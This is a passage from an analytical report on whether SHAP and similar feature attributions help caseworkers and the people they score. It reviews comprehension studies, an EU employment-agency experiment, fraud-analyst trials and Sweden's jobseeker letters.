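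Rago and colleagues tested understanding by asking people to choose the correct meaning of a factor's percentage from four options, so guessing would give a 25% chance of being right. Based on the reported odds, a typical volunteer had roughly a 32% chance of answering correctly with SHAP and 24% with Occlusion-1. For a typical student, the chances were about 24% with SHAP and 39% with Occlusion-1. Neither group did significantly better with one method than with the other.

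Most people could still find the most important factor. Of the volunteers, 72% answered that question correctly at least three times out of four, as did 86% of the students. But most did not know what the length of a bar meant. The definition test may have been too hard, as the researchers acknowledge. The right answer for SHAP was vaguely worded, and one of the wrong answers, "The portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", is close to the loose description many people would give of an attribution.

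Felt understanding followed a different pattern. On a scale from 0 to 10, volunteers gave the sentences 6.55, SHAP charts 5.62 and Occlusion-1 charts 5.49. Students gave them 6.73, 6.18 and 6.81, respectively. In both groups, only the sentences were rated significantly higher than SHAP charts. Trust was less consistent across the groups. Compared with SHAP charts, volunteers trusted the sentences more, while students trusted the Occlusion-1 charts more. All these differences were smaller than one point.

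An agency choosing a format by these ratings would probably pick the sentences, but it would have no evidence that staff understood them better. The figures in the sentences could also add up to far more than the score. Sentences based on SHAP might have been just as popular, but the study couldn't test that.

### Data scientists and lay readers before 2022

Training in machine learning doesn't prevent these problems. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists who used either SHAP or a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each factor.

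In one study, 11 employees of a large technology company explored a model of people's incomes. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a strange spike in the charts. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One person noticed that 38 seemed to be the best age for a high income, couldn't explain why, and decided that it made sense because the chart clearly showed it.

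Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged factor names, so that the least important factors appeared the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did, and few voiced suspicion.

When shown a chart for a single case, 5.6% of participants could accurately explain the score axis, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. These figures combine users of both tools, so they don't measure understanding of SHAP alone. On questions with right answers, SHAP users were less accurate than users of the other tool and found the work more demanding. People who read the charts more accurately also thought the model was less ready for use, which fits the later finding about the biased loan model.

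In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for an illusion of explanatory depth in people without technical training. This is the common belief that we understand how something works, which tends to weaken when we have to explain it. Participants explored a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell coloured by its SHAP attribution. They could load more requests or invent their own to see what the model would predict.

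The researchers supervised 40 people by video and recruited another 107 through Prolific. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

| Stage | Supervised group | Prolific volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing scores without attributions | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
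| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked people to predict which of five bands a risk would fall into, and two asked them to pick the highest or lowest risk from three requests. The supervised group got 2.85 right on average and the Prolific volunteers got 2.66, while guessing would have averaged about 1.86. By the end, the volunteers were less sure of their understanding than before they saw any attributions.

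Some of that fall is unsurprising, because most people would lower their rating after learning they had got five of eight answers wrong. The study also had no group that took the test without SHAP, so it can't show how much the attributions helped. Ratings were highest straight after the demonstration, so an agency should be wary of collecting them at that point.

More recent work suggests that specialists can also trust SHAP too little. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, including Kaur, (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on Titanic passenger records. Novices got 80.9% of the reading questions right and experts got 74.2%, and both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. The groups are too small for this gap to mean much, but the experts had no great advantage.

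The novices based their whole understanding of the data on SHAP. One remembered a chart backwards, as showing that men were more likely to survive, and judged a prediction plausible on that basis. Experts mostly checked SHAP against their own ideas, and many set it aside because they couldn't work out how it calculated its values. One was unsure whether an attribution of −0.86 was a slope. Several blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, and only two told these apart. An agency's analysts could make the same mistake by dismissing an odd bar in a chart as a quirk of SHAP when it is the first sign of a bad record.

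### How far these results apply to caseworkers

None of these studies tested caseworkers. The six-chart and trust-junk experiments used only online volunteers, as did part of the cancer study and the larger part of Chromik and colleagues' work. These volunteers usually don't know of similar cases to check a chart against, and their mistakes affect no one. They may also hurry. Chromik and colleagues' online volunteers spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the SHAP table, compared with 9.8 minutes in the supervised group.

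Online recruitment can also bring in unsuitable participants. Naqvi and colleagues recruited their first round of participants through public forums, then excluded them because most knew less than their test scores implied and were using generative AI during the sessions.

The levels of trust in these studies are therefore a poor guide to how much trust an agency would see, as the gap between screeners and non-experts in the Sibyl study suggests. The reading errors are more likely to recur in agencies, because data scientists and medical students made them too. Caseworkers may find charts harder to read than the participants did, because the models in these studies had two to 15 factors and the Colorado model had 461.

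### Common misreadings

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) looked more closely at where people's reasoning goes wrong. They interviewed nine people with no machine-learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. All nine could use a SHAP chart to rank the factors and say whether each had raised or lowered the score, but several drew conclusions the chart couldn't support. The list below combines this study's findings with those of the other studies, using invented examples from social agencies.

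- People take the sign of an attribution as a guide to what would happen if the factor changed, as four of the nine did. A jobseeker wants to work 20 hours a week, and this lowers the prospects score, so a counsellor suggests asking for 30. The bar only compares 20 hours with the baseline, and the model might give an even lower score for 30.
- People treat the chart as advice, as three of the nine did. Frequent house moves raise a child's risk score, so a caseworker discourages a mother from moving again, although she wants to get away from a violent partner.
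- People forget the baseline. A jobseeker sees that "one training course completed" lowered the score and concludes that the course was a waste of time. The average jobseeker in the comparison group may have completed two.
- People confuse an attribution with the model's prediction, as many of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey did. A supervisor sees 0.72 next to "less than 1 year old" and reads it as a 72% chance of removal, but the figure is in log-odds.
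- People turn one case into a general rule, which was a common problem for Chromik and colleagues' participants. A parent's time in jail has a long bar in one family's chart, so a screener expects it to matter as much for every family. Its effect may depend on the child's age or on who lives in the home.
- People assume that the model used everything on the screen, a mistake that Correll and colleagues deliberately encouraged. A case page mentions that a father has finished a parenting programme, and a screener thinks the score already takes this into account.
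- People take a sensible list of factors as proof that the score is right. A manager sees past referrals and a father's criminal record at the top of a chart and finds the high score convincing, but the record belongs to another man with the same name.

Giving people more explanations doesn't reliably correct these errors. Xuan and colleagues showed their interviewees a SHAP chart, a graph of how the score would respond to changes in each factor, and a list of the smallest changes that would produce a better score. Together, these contained the answers to all the questions. People still tended to use their favourite for everything, and sometimes took a second explanation to confirm a mistake they had made with the first. A chatbot that answered each question with the right kind of explanation didn't solve the problem either, because people never learnt why their original reading was wrong.

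The researchers then built a chatbot that explains why the current chart can't answer a question before providing one that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions, with both SHAP charts and the response graphs. The counsellor in the first example would learn that the bar compares 20 hours with the baseline, and would then see the model's scores for other hours. Those scores still wouldn't show whether longer hours would help the jobseeker find work.

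## Whether attributions change caseworkers' decisions

Comprehension tests can't show whether attributions improve casework, because a caseworker can misread a chart and still decide well, or read it correctly and ignore it. Researchers can find out only by showing SHAP explanations to some staff and not others, then comparing how the two groups' real cases turn out. There seems to be only one published experiment of this kind in a social agency, at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors who saw SHAP explanations were slightly more confident, but overall their decisions were about as good as before. Trials with fraud reviewers have had similar results.

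### The employment-agency experiment

People who lose their jobs have to register with this agency to get financial support. A counsellor then rates each person's risk of long-term unemployment (being involuntarily out of work for a year or more) as low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, six job centres tried out a new model to help with these ratings. The researchers trained it with XGBoost, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, using 89 factors about the jobseeker and six about the job centre.

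All the counsellors saw the model's rating and the probability behind it. The 79 counsellors in three centres also saw six factors chosen by SHAP, while the 77 in the other three centres got no explanation. For a high rating, the list showed the six factors that had raised the risk most. For a low rating, it showed the six that had lowered it most, and for a medium rating, three of each. The list for a high-risk jobseeker therefore left out every factor in the person's favour, even if the model had given weight to several.

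Counsellors could keep the model's rating or replace it with their own, and then scored their confidence in the final decision from 1 to 5. To check the ratings' accuracy, the researchers collected data in December 2021 on which jobseekers had become long-term unemployed.

*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) reports that the explanations slightly increased confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. These are average effects, so the explanations could still have helped in some cases and done harm in others. Two later papers on the same experiment looked for such differences.

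### Reasons that counsellors already believed

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) suspected in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* that SHAP would encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs. If so, counsellors would feel more confident in a rating when the screen listed factors they already thought important.

The researchers inferred counsellors' beliefs from their decisions instead of asking them. They used a LASSO regression, the kind of model behind the Colorado risk score, to predict counsellors' final ratings from jobseekers' records. They increased the penalty on weights until only seven factors were left: age, two age bands, a job that ended with its contract, a social integration subsidy, past suspensions of the subsidy, and past long-term unemployment. They took these to be the counsellors' shared beliefs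 about what matters.

For each case, they then counted how many of the seven were among SHAP's six factors. They did the same for the centres without explanations, using the factors that SHAP would have listed. The table shows average confidence, calculated from their regression.

| | No matches | Four or more matches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without SHAP | 3.88 | 3.73 | −0.14 |
| With SHAP | 3.63 | 3.77 | +0.14 |

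When four or more factors matched, counsellors with SHAP were 0.03 points more confident than those without it. When no factors matched, they were 0.25 points less confident. The main result is the gap between these two differences, which is 0.284 points before rounding. Most of the gap comes from the cases where no factors matched, so unfamiliar reasons seem to have lowered counsellors' confidence more than familiar ones raised it.

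Cases with no matches also seem to have been rare, judging by the size of the standard errors. When Wan and colleagues compared four or more matches with two or fewer, the gap shrank to 0.028 points, equivalent to one counsellor in 36 moving up a point on the scale.

Wan and colleagues call the relative boost in confidence unwarranted, because familiar reasons don't make a rating more accurate. They warn that a counsellor with two equally high-risk jobseekers might give more help to the one whose explanation feels right. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. If unfamiliar reasons tend to come with unusual cases, where the model may be less reliable, being less confident in those ratings could be sensible.

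### Whose beliefs were they?

The seven factors may not be the counsellors' own beliefs. Counsellors saw the model's rating before giving their final one, so whenever they went along with it, anything that influenced the model also influenced their rating. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this, but assume that the final ratings are close to purely human judgement. Their follow-up paper includes a similar regression on the model's own ratings, which finds five of the same seven factors and so gives a reason to doubt that assumption.

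The social integration subsidy shows the problem most clearly. Jobseekers who received it tended to end up with a high final rating, so the subsidy counted as a factor counsellors believed in. But when counsellors changed the model's rating for these jobseekers, they tended to lower it, apparently because they gave the subsidy less weight than the model did.

These changes to the model's ratings are probably better evidence of what counsellors believed, and Wan and colleagues analysed them separately. Counsellors tended to raise the risk rating for people from outside the EU, people from Portuguese-speaking African countries and people who had left school after ninth grade. They tended to lower it for college graduates and former students. When a counsellor raised a rating and SHAP's list included at least two of the factors linked to raising it, the effect on confidence was 0.265 points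 higher than when the list included none. The equivalent difference for lowered ratings was 0.099 points.

The result for raised ratings is more worrying, because a factor like citizenship can reflect prejudice as well as experience. A counsellor who already thinks foreigners struggle to find work might see citizenship on the list and feel vindicated. The analysis can't show whether this happened, because it treats all the counsellors as having the same beliefs.

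### Thousands of cases but only six centres

Wan and colleagues report that the 0.284-point gap is significant at the 1% level. They used a randomisation test, which shuffles the data many times and counts how many shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one. If fewer than 1% of shuffles do, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The test shuffled individual cases, but it should have shuffled job centres, because the experiment assigned SHAP to whole centres. Cases in one centre share the same managers, habits and local job market, so they aren't independent. There are only 20 ways to choose which three of the six centres get SHAP, so even if the real choice produced the largest gap, the probability of that happening by chance would be 5%. The experiment couldn't have produced a result at the 1% level, however strong the effect was.

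Wan and colleagues defend their finding by noting that the counsellors in the two groups didn't differ significantly in age, education, gender or length of service, though they did differ in how many people they saw each month. They also note that the gap grew with the difference in the number of matches, a pattern they think differences between centres are highly unlikely to explain.

Neither defence is strong enough. The calculation removes constant differences between the centres, such as one office being generally more confident, but not differences in how offices react to unusual cases. If staff in one of the SHAP centres had always felt less sure about people with uncommon records, that alone could create a gap that grows with the number of matches. The finding is a reasonable hunch about how people respond to explanations, but the evidence for it is much weaker than its p-values imply.

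*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) describes a Swiss trial that avoided both problems. In the canton of Fribourg, 86 caseworkers first recorded how long they thought each jobseeker would be out of work, then saw a model's prediction for a random half of their cases. Researchers could therefore compare each caseworker with themselves, without having to infer what they had believed beforehand.

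The Swiss caseworkers saw no attributions. According to the trial's registry entry, *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers*, their screen showed a number of days, a "job chances barometer" and a sentence about the level of risk. The caseworkers learned from the predictions. The agency wanted them to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment, but they instead arranged more early meetings with people who had good prospects. Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers feared blame if an easy case took longer than predicted. Even if attributions improved caseworkers' estimates of risk, they might therefore not direct more help to the people the agency wanted to prioritize.

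### When an explanation contradicted the counsellor

The second follow-up to the employment-agency experiment found signs of harm. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) looked for factors that the model and the counsellors treated in opposite ways, and found one, college education. The model tended to give college graduates a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings. With SHAP, a counsellor could see college education listed as a reason for a high rating, without an explanation of why.

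The researchers analysed 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk. When college education wasn't on the list, counsellors with SHAP were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without it. When college education was on the list, they were 13.9 points less accurate than counsellors in the other centres with similar cases.

Most of the loss in accuracy came when counsellors overruled the model. In cases with college education on the list, accuracy was about 19 points lower with SHAP than without it among counsellors who overruled the high rating, and about 7 points lower among those who kept it. Counsellors who kept the rating were about 0.17 points more confident with SHAP, while those who overruled it were slightly less confident. This breakdown is somewhat uncertain because SHAP may also have changed which ratings counsellors overruled.

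Wan and colleagues think the surprising factor drew attention away from other relevant facts. This fits the pattern, but it is a guess because they didn't measure attention. If it is right, the counsellors rejected ratings they should have kept, which is the reverse of automation bias. An agency that worried only about staff accepting too many ratings would miss this mistake.

The 2024 paper seems to contradict the earlier finding of a negligible effect on decisions, but it covers only high-risk ratings. It also has the same problem of the six centres, and there is no sign that its standard errors allow for it. The experiment ran into the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when finding work became much harder, so a counsellor who lowered a graduate's rating for good reasons in January 2020 could have been wrong only because of a lockdown. The pandemic affected both groups, but not necessarily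 to the same extent in all six places.

### Eight versions of SHAP

A larger experiment, published by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues in April 2026, tested whether it matters which version of SHAP people see. In total, 37 participants carried out 3,735 case reviews. The eight versions differed in the values they substituted for unknown factors, and some reviews had no explanation, for comparison. The cases concerned card fraud, credit, income and health in pregnancy, and none came from a social agency. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, which makes their unfavourable findings about explanations a little more convincing.

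Participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences based on them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. They also said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

The audit reports its results as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of something in one condition divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. If reviewers without an explanation feel strongly confident about 40% of cases, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise the odds by 58%, to 1.05, which is 51% of cases. The share of cases would rise by only 11 percentage points.

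In the table, confidence and accuracy are relative to having no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| Version of SHAP | Confidence | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1.58 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.55 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| Mean baseline | 1.49 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| Filtered conditional | 1.30 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Zero baseline | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.57 |
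| Joint-marginal | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| Marginal | 1.11 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| Uniform | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The paper's abstract overstates the results when it says that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence". All eight estimates are above 1, but only the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions clearly raised confidence. The filtered conditional version is borderline, and the other four results could easily be due to chance. Those four include the marginal version, which a screener would need in order to see what the model used.

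None of the versions reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out gains or losses that an agency would care a great deal about. For the conditional version, the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.68 to 1.44. If people are right 70% of the time without an explanation, that range means they would be right 61% to 77% of the time with one.

People weren't always more confident with clearer explanations. They found the filtered conditional version more confusing than average, but if anything they were more confident with it than with no explanation. The joint-marginal version was the clearest, but its effect on confidence was small and uncertain.

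Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe higher confidence with unchanged accuracy as a risk of automation bias. They are right that it is a risk, but to demonstrate the bias they would have to show that people accepted more wrong scores when they saw an explanation. The closest evidence in the audit is that people were far less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth. They may have followed bad scores, or the cases may have been hard for both people and the model.

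### Trials with professional fraud analysts

The only participants in two earlier trials were the same three professionals, who reviewed online purchases that were hard for a retailer's model to classify. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, first gave them only the details of each purchase, then added the model's score, and finally added an explanation listing six factors. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the trial under more realistic conditions and added two kinds of fake explanation, one with factors picked at random and one with useless facts such as the seconds on the purchase's timestamp.

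| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Seconds per case, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| Details, score and random factors | Not tested | Not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 |
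| Details, score and useless facts | Not tested | Not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 |

In the 2021 trial, analysts given the score without explanations were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing because half of the purchases were fraudulent. Adding SHAP raised their accuracy by almost nine points. Someone selling an explanation tool could truthfully advertise that gain without mentioning that the analysts had done slightly better with no model. The gain also wasn't statistically significant, as Jesus and colleagues report, although Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as significant. Each condition had only 200 or 300 purchases, and the analysts went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

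The 2024 trial used 500 purchases for each condition and kept the real fraud rate of about 15%. Analysts could also pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they do in their normal work. This time SHAP made no significant difference to accuracy, but it added 16 seconds to each decision.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, because approving every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated how much revenue the retailer lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what it could have earned. They counted blocking a genuine $100 purchase as an $80 loss and approving a fraudulent one as a $300 loss. The retailer lost 8.9% with the score alone and 9.7% with SHAP, which isn't a significant difference. Accuracy has the same flaw in child protection, with more serious consequences, because it treats a missed injury and a needless investigation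 as equally bad.

The analysts still felt better informed with real explanations from SHAP and two other methods, and said they were sure of their decision over ten percentage points more often than with the score alone. They were less confident with the fake explanations and rated the information much worse, so they could evidently tell something was wrong. But their decisions were about as good with fake explanations as with real ones.

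The order of the trial weakens what looks like strong evidence that the content of the explanations didn't matter. The analysts saw the SHAP explanations first and the fake ones last, and by then they may have learnt to ignore the explanation panel.

Research on other kinds of decisions gives little reason to expect more. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support on visual reasoning tasks. Showing people the AI's prediction provided most of the gain in accuracy, and adding other information made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, and that explanations had no significant effect on this. These averages cover very different tasks, so they don't rule out a display that works well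 for a particular job.

### When an attribution could help

The best argument for showing attributions is that staff know things that aren't in the records. In *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) found that counsellors in Flanders appear to have valuable private information about jobseekers. *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment* (2018) describes an earlier dashboard that showed unemployment risk and its contributing factors. While it was being built, counsellors told the developers that a person's motivation mattered a lot to their decisions. The records didn't include motivation, so the developers used people's reasons for leaving the register as a rough substitute.

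Attributions could also expose a wrong or outdated record. Suppose a jobseeker gets a high risk score and the screen lists "three previous spells of unemployment" as the main reason. The counsellor knows that one of them was parental leave entered under the wrong code. The counsellor can correct the entry and run the model again. With only a score, the counsellor would have no particular reason to check that entry.

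This works only if the mistake has a large attribution, and some serious mistakes don't. In the earlier example, the model adds 0.3 to a child's score on the log-odds scale for each past referral, and the average child has 3.5 referrals. If a child has had eight referrals but four are in a duplicate file under a misspelt name, the attribution for the four recorded referrals is 0.3 × (4 − 3.5), or 0.15, which probably wouldn't make a list of the top six. With the correct record, it would be 1.35. The mistake makes the child's referral count look average, and SHAP gives small attributions to average values, so the display would direct the screener's attention to other features.

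Nobody seems to have tested whether attributions help caseworkers find wrong records. The nearest evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), in which online volunteers estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. These models were simple enough for people to read directly, so SHAP explanations might do better or worse.

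People may also explain away signs that something is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on judging the quality of tutoring, describes earlier research in which a correct AI decision came with a flawed explanation. Most participants tried to make sense of the explanation rather than immediately doubting the decision. The data scientist who accepted 38 as the best age for a high income did much the same. A screener who sees an odd factor might likewise invent a story about the family rather than check the file.

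Staff can sometimes correct for bad or incomplete scores without attributions, as they did during the technical glitch in Allegheny County. A score alone may even prompt them to look beyond it. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which giving teams a score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. Discussion notes suggest that the score drew attention to facts the model didn't have.

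A useful test of SHAP would add deliberate errors to some records in a practice session and compare three screens: the score alone, the score with attributions, and the score with a plain list of the facts the model used. The plain list matters because it might reveal the same mistakes, including the child's missing referrals, without implying that only the top six facts need checking. It would also have corrected the belief in Douglas County that parents' criminal records affected the score.

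### Prompts that make staff check

If people tend to glance at an explanation and move on, an agency could use a tool that makes them think for themselves, for example by having them make their own decision before they see the AI's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with simply showing explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

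That experiment used online volunteers, and it isn't clear that caseworkers have the same problem. In Douglas County, where teams were supposed to discuss each report before opening the score, staff mostly dismissed scores they disagreed with. Making people commit to an answer first may protect them against a bad score but also make them less willing to accept a good one. The Swiss trial can't settle this, because all the caseworkers recorded their own prediction first, whether or not they then saw the model's.

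The override rules in Allegheny County and in Austria's planned tool are also prompts, but counterproductive ones. Both require a reason for overriding a score but not for accepting one, which makes accepting easier.

It would be fairer to ask caseworkers the same question whatever they decide, such as "Is any of this information wrong or out of date?" or "What do you know that isn't listed here?" Either question would give them a definite use for the SHAP list, and their answers might help the agency correct its records. Busy staff might well click "no" every time, though, and no published trial appears to have tested such questions with caseworkers.

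People also get better at checking only if they find out when they were wrong. The counsellors in the employment-agency experiment received no feedback on their accuracy, and Wan and colleagues recommend showing staff where they and the model each made mistakes. The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the lack of feedback was an important difference from their normal work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to what people learn from working with AI.

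Some agencies can provide feedback more easily than others. A job centre can learn within about a year whether someone rated high-risk found work. A child-protection agency whose score predicts removal within two years has to wait much longer, and its own investigation can affect whether the child is removed.

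## What the person who was scored is told

Caseworkers can compare a score with the case file, but the person scored usually knows only what the agency sends them, and the agency may send nothing.

From 2020, Sweden's public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, sent jobseekers letters naming the factors behind its decisions about them. The software ranked most of these factors with LIME, not SHAP, but many of the letters' faults were unrelated to that choice. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (Berman, 2024) analyses the letters' wording and compares it with how the agency made its decisions.

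### From a job chance to a letter

The letters concerned Prepare and Match, a programme that gives jobseekers training or guidance from a provider they choose. A neural network first estimated each person's chance of finding work within six months. The agency had trained it on 1.1 million snapshots of jobseekers, collected over ten years. It used personal facts such as age, gender, education and past unemployment, as well as levels of unemployment, income, education and citizenship in the person's postal area.

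A simple rule then combined this estimate with how long the person had been unemployed and put them into one of three groups: too near to the job market, suitable for the programme, or too far from the job market. Only people in the middle group got a place. Officials set the cut-offs between the groups and sometimes moved them, partly to keep enrolment within budget.

The caseworker who met the jobseeker saw the recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors. The agency told caseworkers to follow the recommendation in most cases. To overrule a refusal, they had to contact a special working group that rarely made exceptions, and some caseworkers were reluctant to try.

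After the meeting, software filled in a template letter. Successful applicants read that the agency had used statistics to assess how close they were to the job market, and that four factors had "primarily" contributed to the assessment. In a sample letter, these were unemployment duration, unemployment history, city of residence and working time. The software always put unemployment duration first and used LIME to rank the rest. Caseworkers were told not to edit the text. Jobseekers who didn't get a place received written reasons only if they asked for them.

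Berman's analysis covers the programme's first version, which the agency replaced in April 2023, according to Arbetsförmedlingen's *Ökad kostnadseffektivitet i matchningstjänsterna*. The agency seems to have kept using the statistical tool, since an October 2023 report (Arbetsförmedlingen, 2023) has a section on an improved version. It is unclear whether the letters still name factors or whether LIME still ranks them.

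### What the letters left out

The letters named factors but did not show whether each one had raised or lowered the person's chance of finding a job, or by how much. Jobseekers can sometimes work this out in part. Someone who lost their job a month ago and is "too near" to the job market can guess that a month counts as a short time. But Berman also describes a 45-year-old who has been out of work for a year and gets a place. Both factors might indicate a moderate distance from the job market, or one might indicate a short distance and the other a long one. The jobseeker could easily pick the wrong explanation and think they had understood the decision.

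The letter could even list a factor as a reason for a decision that factor counted against. Berman gives the example of a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated 40% chance of finding a job, which makes them "too near" to the job market. Their age lowered the estimate and so moved them further from the job market, but if age is on the list, the letter presents it as a reason for the "too near" result. This happens because LIME's list explains the network's estimate, while the letter uses it to explain the final decision.

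Always putting unemployment duration first was misleading too. Its effect on the decision shrank as the months went by, so the network's estimate probably mattered more for people who had been out of work for a long time.

Neither the letters nor the agency's website mentioned the cut-offs. A jobseeker who missed out because officials had moved a cut-off could therefore read that they were "far away from" the job market, as if only their own circumstances had mattered. The letters were also vague about who had decided. They used "we" and carried a caseworker's signature, although software had written the text and the caseworker had little power to overrule a refusal.

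Replacing LIME with SHAP would have fixed few of these problems.

| Fault in the letters | Why it happened | What SHAP would change |
|---|---|---|
| No direction or size for any factor | The template printed only names | Nothing, unless the agency also changed the template |
| Unemployment duration always first | The agency fixed its position | Nothing |
| Factors listed for a decision they had counted against | The list explained the job chance, not the decision | Nothing, if SHAP explained the same estimate |
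| No mention of the cut-offs | The agency left them out | Nothing |
| A ranking that might change if the software ran again | LIME uses random samples | Probably less variation, though KernelSHAP uses random samples too |

LIME produces a signed number for each factor, such as +0.4% for age, so the agency had some of the missing information but didn't give it to jobseekers. If it had printed SHAP attributions in full, jobseekers would have seen the direction and size of each factor's effect on their score, but they would also have needed an explanation of the baseline.

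### Whether a jobseeker could challenge the decision

Swedish law allows people to appeal a decision that affects their situation in a "not insignificant way". Berman contrasts the jobseekers' letters with a sample letter from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency about cutting a person's sickness benefit. In that letter, the agency explains that half compensation requires a loss of at least half the person's capacity to work, and that it relied on the fact that the person has worked 24 hours a week for more than three months. The recipient can reply that the hours are wrong, or that working them doesn't prove a recovery.

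The jobseekers' letters contained nothing as specific to dispute. They mentioned "unemployment duration" but not the number of months on file, so someone whose record had the wrong start date would have had no reason to suspect the error. Caseworkers also struggled, even with ten factors on screen. In an earlier evaluation, one said it was sometimes impossible to understand "what tilts the scale" when the answer was no.

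Berman didn't interview any jobseekers, so the study can't show how they read the letters or how many wanted to appeal. But the text of the letters clearly leaves out facts and cut-offs that a reader can't work out.

Berman suggests two ways to rewrite the letter. One explains that a statistical tool estimates the person's need for support and that the agency sorts people into three groups using its current enrolment criteria. It ends with the caseworker stating that they agree with the result. It names no factors, because Berman considers LIME's rankings too unreliable. This version would be more honest than the old letter, but it would give a disappointed jobseeker even less information for challenging the result.

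The other version also tells the jobseeker that their need for support is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and that the programme is for people between 3 and 7. Someone who scored 8 would then know how narrowly they had missed out. For this to work, the agency would have to include current unemployment in the model instead of adding it through a separate rule.

### What would have changed the result

Another way to explain a decision is to tell the person what would have changed it. Researchers call this a counterfactual or contrastive explanation. It can give a very different impression from a list of attributions, even when both describe the same model correctly.

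In an invented example, an agency's linear model estimates that a 55-year-old woman looking for work has a 22% chance of finding it. The average is 40%, and the agency's programme accepts people with a chance of at least 30%. The attributions are marginal SHAP values.

| Fact | Attribution | Her estimated chance if only this fact were different |
|---|---|---|
| Age 55 | −9 points | 30.4% at age 41 |
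| Wants only part-time work | −6 points | 29.5% if she wanted full-time work |
| No driving licence | −5 points | 32% with a licence |
| Many vacancies nearby | +2 points | 17% with few vacancies |

If she treated the attributions as a list of things to fix, she would start with her working hours, since she can't change her age. That would leave her half a point short of a place. A licence would take her to 32% and get her a place, but she might dismiss it because adding 5 points to 22% gives only 27%.

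The attributions mislead her because they are measured against the average jobseeker. In this model a licence adds 10 points, and half of all jobseekers have one, so not having one lowers her score by 5 points relative to the average. Wanting full-time work adds only 7.5 points, but 80% of jobseekers want it, so not wanting it lowers her score by 6.

Suppose officials had raised the cut-off from 20% to 30% the week before. Her attributions would be the same under both cut-offs, but she would have got a place under the old one. She most needs an explanation of the cut-off, which SHAP can't provide because it explains only her 22% score.

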